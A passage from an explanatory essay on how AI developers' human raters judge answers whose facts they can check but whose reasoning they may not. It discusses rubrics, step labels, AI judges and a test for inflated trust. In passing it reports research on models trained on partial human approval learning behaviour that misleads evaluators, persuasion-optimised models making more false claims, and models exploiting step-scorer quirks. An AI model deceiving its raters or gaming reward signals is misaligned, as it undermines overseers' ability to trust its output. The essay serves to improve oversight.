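*F* is the number of correct claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *λ* and *μ* weight the second and third parts. A language model decides whether the answer is better overall than one from a reference model. With this reward, the share of false or unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and the number of correct claims rose by 23%. Overall helpfulness, as judged by a language model, did not fall.

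The first two parts would not improve the reasoning in the screening answer. If the checker confirms the four facts but finds no page that gives the chance of illness, the first part is 4/6, or 0.67, whether the answer concludes 90% or 9%. Leaving out the conclusion raises the first part to 4/5, or 0.80, and doesn't change the second. Only the third part can favour the correct conclusion, and only if the language model classifies it as correct.

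*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to reward answers for including more of the relevant facts as well as for making true claims. Rewarding completeness would discourage very short answers, but neither measure tests whether one claim follows from another. Automatic checks of final results, as in mathematics and programming, test the reasoning better, though a correct result can still come from a faulty argument.

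### Training for persuasion

A study of political persuasion shows what can happen when developers select answers for their effect on readers. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

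Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, while simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-filled conversations may have contributed.

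The study also tested a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn, it selected the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 options. For two open models, this added 2.3 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points. It also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. If each additional claim increased the persuasive effect by 0.30 points, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model probably also selected replies for other qualities.

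The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy much more in the most persuasive models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% of the time with other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling another model to fabricate information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

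Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, which is different from a rater's approval. They asked participants for their own political opinions rather than ratings of the replies' quality, and did not ask them to look anything up, so the claims were checkable but not verified. A rater who looks up claims should penalise false ones, so training on her verdicts should make the claims she checks more accurate. Any decline in accuracy would be more likely in the parts she doesn't check. The study is evidence that answers full of checkable claims can change beliefs, and that selecting for belief change can reduce a quality that nobody is rewarding.

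### Facts and reasoning after training

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval can raise evaluators' error rates. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple theoretical cases in which a human evaluator sees only part of what an AI system does. Training on her judgments can then favour behaviour she overvalues, or a worse method that she is less likely to undervalue. A rater who sees the whole answer but can't assess its reasoning is in a similar position.

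No published experiment appears to have shown that training on partly checked human ratings improves a model's factual accuracy while its reasoning stays the same or gets worse. That prediction is an inference from separate findings about how people judge answers and how models respond to rewards. The strength of the effect would depend on how much verified details inflate raters' trust in the whole answer, which is also unknown.

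Two studies come close to showing that a model's reasoning can get worse as its facts become better supported. Chen and colleagues saw correct facts accompany a less relevant answer, but their reward came from software, and a less relevant answer isn't necessarily less well reasoned. Menick and colleagues used human ratings. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, they compared the first answer from their reinforcement-trained model with the one their reward model ranked highest out of 16. The share of answers that were both plausible and supported rose from 46.3% to 66.9%. Yet the share that raters found plausible, whether supported or not, declined as the reward model chose from more answers. Choosing from more answers therefore seems to have improved their support while making some of them worse replies. But "plausible" meant only that an answer was a reasonable reply, so this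 doesn't show that the reasoning got worse.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on ratings of the same answers. The first copy's ratings would come from people who only looked up facts, and the second's from people who also checked the reasoning. Experts would then score the facts and reasoning in each copy's answers separately, without knowing which copy wrote them. If the two copies did equally well on facts but the first did worse on reasoning, the lack of reasoning checks would be the likely cause. Comparing the first copy only with the original model could miss this harm, because training might improve the copy's reasoning somewhat for other reasons.

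## Rating an answer when only part can be checked

A company can change how its raters work before anyone knows how much verified details inflate their trust in an entire answer. Several procedures could help, but researchers have rarely tested them on human raters. Much of the evidence is indirect because it comes from AI models that judge other models' answers.

### Judging the reasoning before the facts

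A rater who has just confirmed four facts may read the answer's reasoning more favourably. To prevent this, a company can have her judge the reasoning and record her verdict before she looks anything up. She can do this without knowing whether the facts are true, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if they were.

Annotators can work with this kind of restricted view. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), five annotators reviewed the same 402 texts that AI models had written before answering. They saw the question and the text, but not the final answer or whether it was correct. They gave each text one of five labels, including "unclear", and marked the passage that supported their choice. Their agreement was high, at 0.873 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they judged only whether a text contained explicit reasoning, which is easier than judging whether the reasoning was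 sound, and nobody compared them with annotators who had seen everything.

Judging the rest of an answer before looking up its facts adds little time, except when a false fact would have let the rater reject the answer at once. But it can't make up for knowledge the rater lacks. If she wrongly thinks that a positive result on a test that detects 90% of cases means a 90% chance of illness, she will make that mistake in either order.

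### Separate scores for facts and reasoning

When a rater gives one overall verdict, four correct facts can make up for a bad inference without anyone noticing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, criticises overall scores for merging different qualities into one number with no stated reason. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that the rater or an AI judge scores individually.

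Separate scores also give a reward model more to learn from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues, in an informal analysis, that a verdict combining *K* equally weighted criteria provides on the order of 1/*K*² as much signal about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With five criteria, that is about 1/25.

The gain disappears if the company averages the scores badly. A rubric that counted the screening answer's five claims equally would give it 80%, even though it gets the user's question wrong. The reasoning score should therefore override the others, so that an answer whose conclusion doesn't follow fails however many of its facts are right.

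Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether AI judges should score criteria together or separately. In one task, GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about how well a response had followed instructions. The researchers measured how similarly the model and human experts ranked the responses, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 0.167 when the model answered all the questions in one request, with answers heavily skewed towards "yes", and 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate request. Agreement was higher, at 0.536, between the model's single overall scores and the experts' overall scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting "yes" answers ignored how much each criterion mattered.

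Scoring each criterion on its own can also remove useful context. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), AI judges did better in all six settings when they also saw the broader headings a criterion belonged to. For example, a rater scoring "uses the right base rate" may need to know that the criterion is part of judging a patient's risk.

### A halo across separate scores

A rater who gives two separate scores may still let one impression decide both. As with Thorndike's officers, a correlation between the scores isn't enough to show whether she did. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), an estimate of each answer's overall quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between verdicts on different criteria. But the estimate was fitted to the judges' own verdicts, so it would also reflect any halo effect in them.

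Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores for different qualities after allowing for the estimated quality of the essay. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved this correlation in AI judges, which is worthwhile but does not remove the problem. Halo is also difficult to measure. An initial comparison suggested that it was at least as large in AI judges as in trained humans, but a check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible excess in the AI judges.

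Scoring each criterion separately seems to matter less for overall accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Its main conclusions were the same whether a judge read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time.

These results don't transfer directly to people. An AI judge can start each request with no record of the last one, but a human rater remembers the facts she has just confirmed. The closest human equivalent is to have one person look up the facts and another judge the reasoning without seeing the results. Successful lookups then can't influence the second person's score, though the two scores might still correlate because both people react to the same confident style. The company would have to pay two people to read each answer, so it might do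 this only for a sample.

### Leaving a judgment open

A rater who can't assess the reasoning needs a way to record that. Google's contractors could reportedly note that they lacked the expertise, but they still had to enter a rating. A better form would list the claims the rater checked, with a source for each, and allow "not assessed" for everything else. A developer could then tell whether a rating was based on the whole answer or on four checked claims.

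"Equally good" is a poor substitute for "not assessed". If raters choose it because they can't tell whether 90% or 9% is correct, their rating trains the reward model to give the two screening answers similar scores, whereas "not assessed" should leave both scores unchanged.

People use such options when they have them. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings of paired conversations. Two annotators agreed 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% with ties excluded. Some of that rise is automatic, because two people agree by chance more often when they choose between two options than among three. But agreement corrected for chance also rose, from 0.189 to 0.304.

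*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a form with two questions about an AI model's explanation: whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. The researchers set aside cases that remained ambiguous. They also had annotators recheck 106 cases for mistakes and revised 65 annotations, so a second look is still necessary even with a clear form.

When raters leave judgments open, the reward model has less data to train on, and the missing judgments aren't a random sample. If raters mostly skip difficult reasoning, the model will learn about reasoning mainly from easy cases. A rater in a hurry could also choose "not assessed" to avoid work, so a company would need to compare how often different raters choose it on similar answers.

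### Choosing which claims to check

The easiest claims to check are usually facts, so a company can require raters to check some claims of each kind. This means sorting the claims first. *ReviewScore* (2025) used an AI model to divide peer reviews into separate points and label each as a claim, an argument or a question, and people then verified the labels. A similar tool could list an answer's facts and inferences and pick some of each at random to check. But the tool could miss an unstated inference, and the rater couldn't tell from the list that it was missing.

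For each fact, the rater can also ask whether the conclusion would change if that fact were wrong. A wrong approval year clearly wouldn't change it, but the effect of a wrong figure for the share of people who have the disease is less obvious. A rater without statistical training might think this figure doesn't matter, because the chatbot reached 90% without using it.

A rater can make the question easier by trying an extreme value. If nobody had the disease, every positive result would be a false alarm and the chance of illness would be zero, however good the test was. So the conclusion must depend on how common the disease is, and an answer that ignores this is incomplete. A rater can discover that much without Bayes' rule, though she still won't know that the right figure is 9%. The procedure takes only a minute or so per fact, but raters would need practice in choosing a revealing extreme,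 and no experiment cited here tested whether they can learn this.

### Labelling each step

Longer reasoning can be judged one step at a time. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released 800,000 human labels that marked steps in solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They found that training on such labels worked significantly better than training only on whether the final answer was right. Their model solved 78% of a representative set of problems from a difficult benchmark. These results are from mathematics, where trained people can usually agree on whether a step is valid.

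Raters can look for the first error instead of labeling every step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the steps after an error inherit it, so it makes little sense to ask whether each is correct by itself. A rater can stop once she finds a mistake, but she still has to examine every step of a sound argument.

Such labels are expensive, and automatic methods have not fully replaced them. One method has a model continue from each step many times and scores the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. But a model can recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these scores deviated markedly from human labels, regardless of the model or the number of continuations. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatic substitutes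 for step labels was very poor at finding the first error, and the model that did best had large-scale step supervision.

Good step labels can still mislead in training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step-scoring system can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning better. The screening answer poses a more basic problem because the chatbot wrote no steps between the percentages and its conclusion. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) distinguishes calculation errors from conceptual errors, such as misapplying a formula. The chatbot's error was conceptual, so a rater who checked only its arithmetic would find nothing to correct.

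### Experts and AI judges

If a rater can't judge an inference, the company can send it to someone who can. If one answer in five needs ten minutes of an expert's time, experts spend an average of two minutes per answer, much less than if they rated everything.

The obvious expert may not have the right skill. The screening question is about medicine, but most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists gave roughly the same wrong answer as the chatbot. The company should therefore test its experts on the kind of inference they will judge. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, required annotators to match an expert standard on at least 80% of a 30-item test before starting.

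Experts should also judge the inference before they see the rater's verdict. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a person corrected labels that an AI model had filled in, and the two agreed closely. The paper acknowledges that agreement would probably have been lower if the person had labelled the texts from scratch.

An AI judge is cheaper than an expert, but a second AI judge may add little information. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of an AI classifier and found that three other AI judges repeated its verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect mistakes in the human labels or unstated rating conventions, but agreement between two AI judges is still weaker evidence than it seems.

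AI judges may be more useful for choosing what an expert sees. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the rubric violations that human annotators had found in research plans. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which covers answers to clinical questions, recommends AI judges as a supplement when experts are scarce, not as a replacement.

### The screening answer from start to finish

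A company could combine these procedures into one process. Its results for the screening answer would depend on what the rater knows:

| Stage | Rater without statistics | Rater with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the reasoning first | Accepts 90%, or marks it "not assessed" | Calculates 9% and finds the error |
| Choose claims of each kind | Has to include the inference, but can't settle it | Includes the inference |
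| Ask what would change the conclusion | May notice that the answer ignores how common the disease is | Sees that this figure is essential |
| Look up the facts | Confirms all four | Confirms all four |
| Score separately | Facts correct, reasoning "not assessed" or "sound" | Facts correct, reasoning flawed |
| Send open judgments to an expert | Error found, if she left the judgment open | Not needed |

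The process fails if the untrained rater is confident. She accepts the 90%, marks the reasoning as sound and never sends it to anyone. Step labels would not help, because she would approve the faulty step. The "Not assessed" label only works for people who recognise that they can't assess something. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants' doubts were a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

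A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which inferences go to an expert. For example, it could send every conclusion about a probability to someone who has passed a test on probability, whatever the first rater thinks. It could also send experts a random sample of the reasoning that raters marked as sound. If the experts found flaws in 15 out of 100 such cases, the company could estimate how much flawed reasoning its raters miss, but it wouldn't know whether confirmed facts had led them to miss it.

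### Tools that make checking faster

Companies can also give raters tools that find or explain the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in a study of 162 members of the public. Participants judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and the third saw an AI model's explanation.

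| Average result | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Both tools made checking faster, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages imply that participants caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with passages and only 40% with explanations. Participants who saw explanations made up some of the difference in overall accuracy because they accepted almost all of the right answers. Their overall accuracy would have been lower in a set with more wrong answers.

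The explanations also increased misplaced trust in the AI system that had written the answers, even though participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than other participants trusted the articles or passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, inferred that the system was accurate, and then checked it less critically.

The experiment may overstate the danger of explanations in general. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had prompted that AI to justify the answer. The AI sometimes objected anyway. An explanation that gives reasons for and against an answer might do less harm.

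Accuracy differed only for answers that listed or summarised several points, where participants with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations. For the screening answer, a tool that retrieves passages would speed up only the four lookups. It would help most if the company let raters spend the saved time on the reasoning instead of rating more answers.

### Measuring inflation among a team's own raters

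A team could test its raters with an experiment that varies two things. Half of the answers would have sound reasoning and half flawed reasoning, and all of their facts would be correct. For each answer, chance would decide whether a rater confirms some of the facts before judging the reasoning. Suppose the team got these results:

| Reasoning that raters approved | No facts confirmed | Facts confirmed first |
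|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 78% |
| Flawed | 50% | 62% |

Confirming the facts raised raters' approval of flawed reasoning by 12 points and of sound reasoning by 8. In this set, correct facts accompany sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so they are no evidence that the reasoning is sound. Both increases therefore indicate inflation, although the 8-point rise also produced more correct verdicts. If approval had risen for sound reasoning and fallen for flawed reasoning, confirming the facts would have helped raters tell the two apart, perhaps by making them think harder about the numbers.

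A rater might object that she has good reason to take correct facts as a sign of sound reasoning, because the chatbot she usually rates tends to get both wrong together. The team can deal with this in two ways. It can tell raters that every fact in the test is correct whether or not the reasoning is sound, and see whether confirming the facts still raises approval. Or it can tell them nothing, ask how likely they think the reasoning is to be sound, and count as inflation only the amount by which confirming the facts raises their estimates beyond what the chatbot's record justifies.

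The team should make the sound and flawed versions of each answer as similar as possible in length, tone and detail, and use the same facts in both. Irons and colleagues had a model write plausible wrong answers and then edited them to match the correct ones. The team should also leave out cases where its experts disagree about which reasoning is flawed. Agreement may be hard to reach. In *RFEval* (2026), which inserts faulty reasoning into problems for AI models, pairs of human annotators agreed less when identifying flaws (0.70, corrected for chance) than when identifying which position a text took (0.92).

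Raters who don't confirm any facts should spend as much time rereading them as the other raters spend confirming them. Otherwise, extra time or familiarity could explain any difference in trust between the two groups. The team should also confirm facts that are irrelevant to the conclusion, such as the approval year, in some answers and relevant facts in others. Relevant figures could help a rater who knows some statistics reject the conclusion, which would hide inflated trust among the other raters.

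Detecting a 10-point rise would take about 780 independent verdicts on flawed answers, the same number as in the direct test outlined earlier. Forty raters who each judged 20 flawed and 20 sound answers would provide 800 such verdicts. If each rater worked under both conditions, differences in leniency between raters would largely cancel out. The team would still have to allow for some questions fooling almost everyone, which might require more questions. At ten minutes per answer, all 1,600 verdicts, including those on sound answers, would take about 270 hours.

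AI judges would be much cheaper than human raters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses three AI models in place of people to test whether justifications help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, because collecting that many human judgments was not feasible. A team could use AI judges to find badly matched answers before the experiment, but it would need to test its own raters to learn how they respond to a successful lookup.

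The same answers could then test the remedies. One group would look up facts first, and another would record a verdict on the reasoning before looking anything up, then give a final rating afterwards. If the second group still rated flawed reasoning higher after the lookups, changing the order would not have been enough, and the team could train on the first verdict instead.
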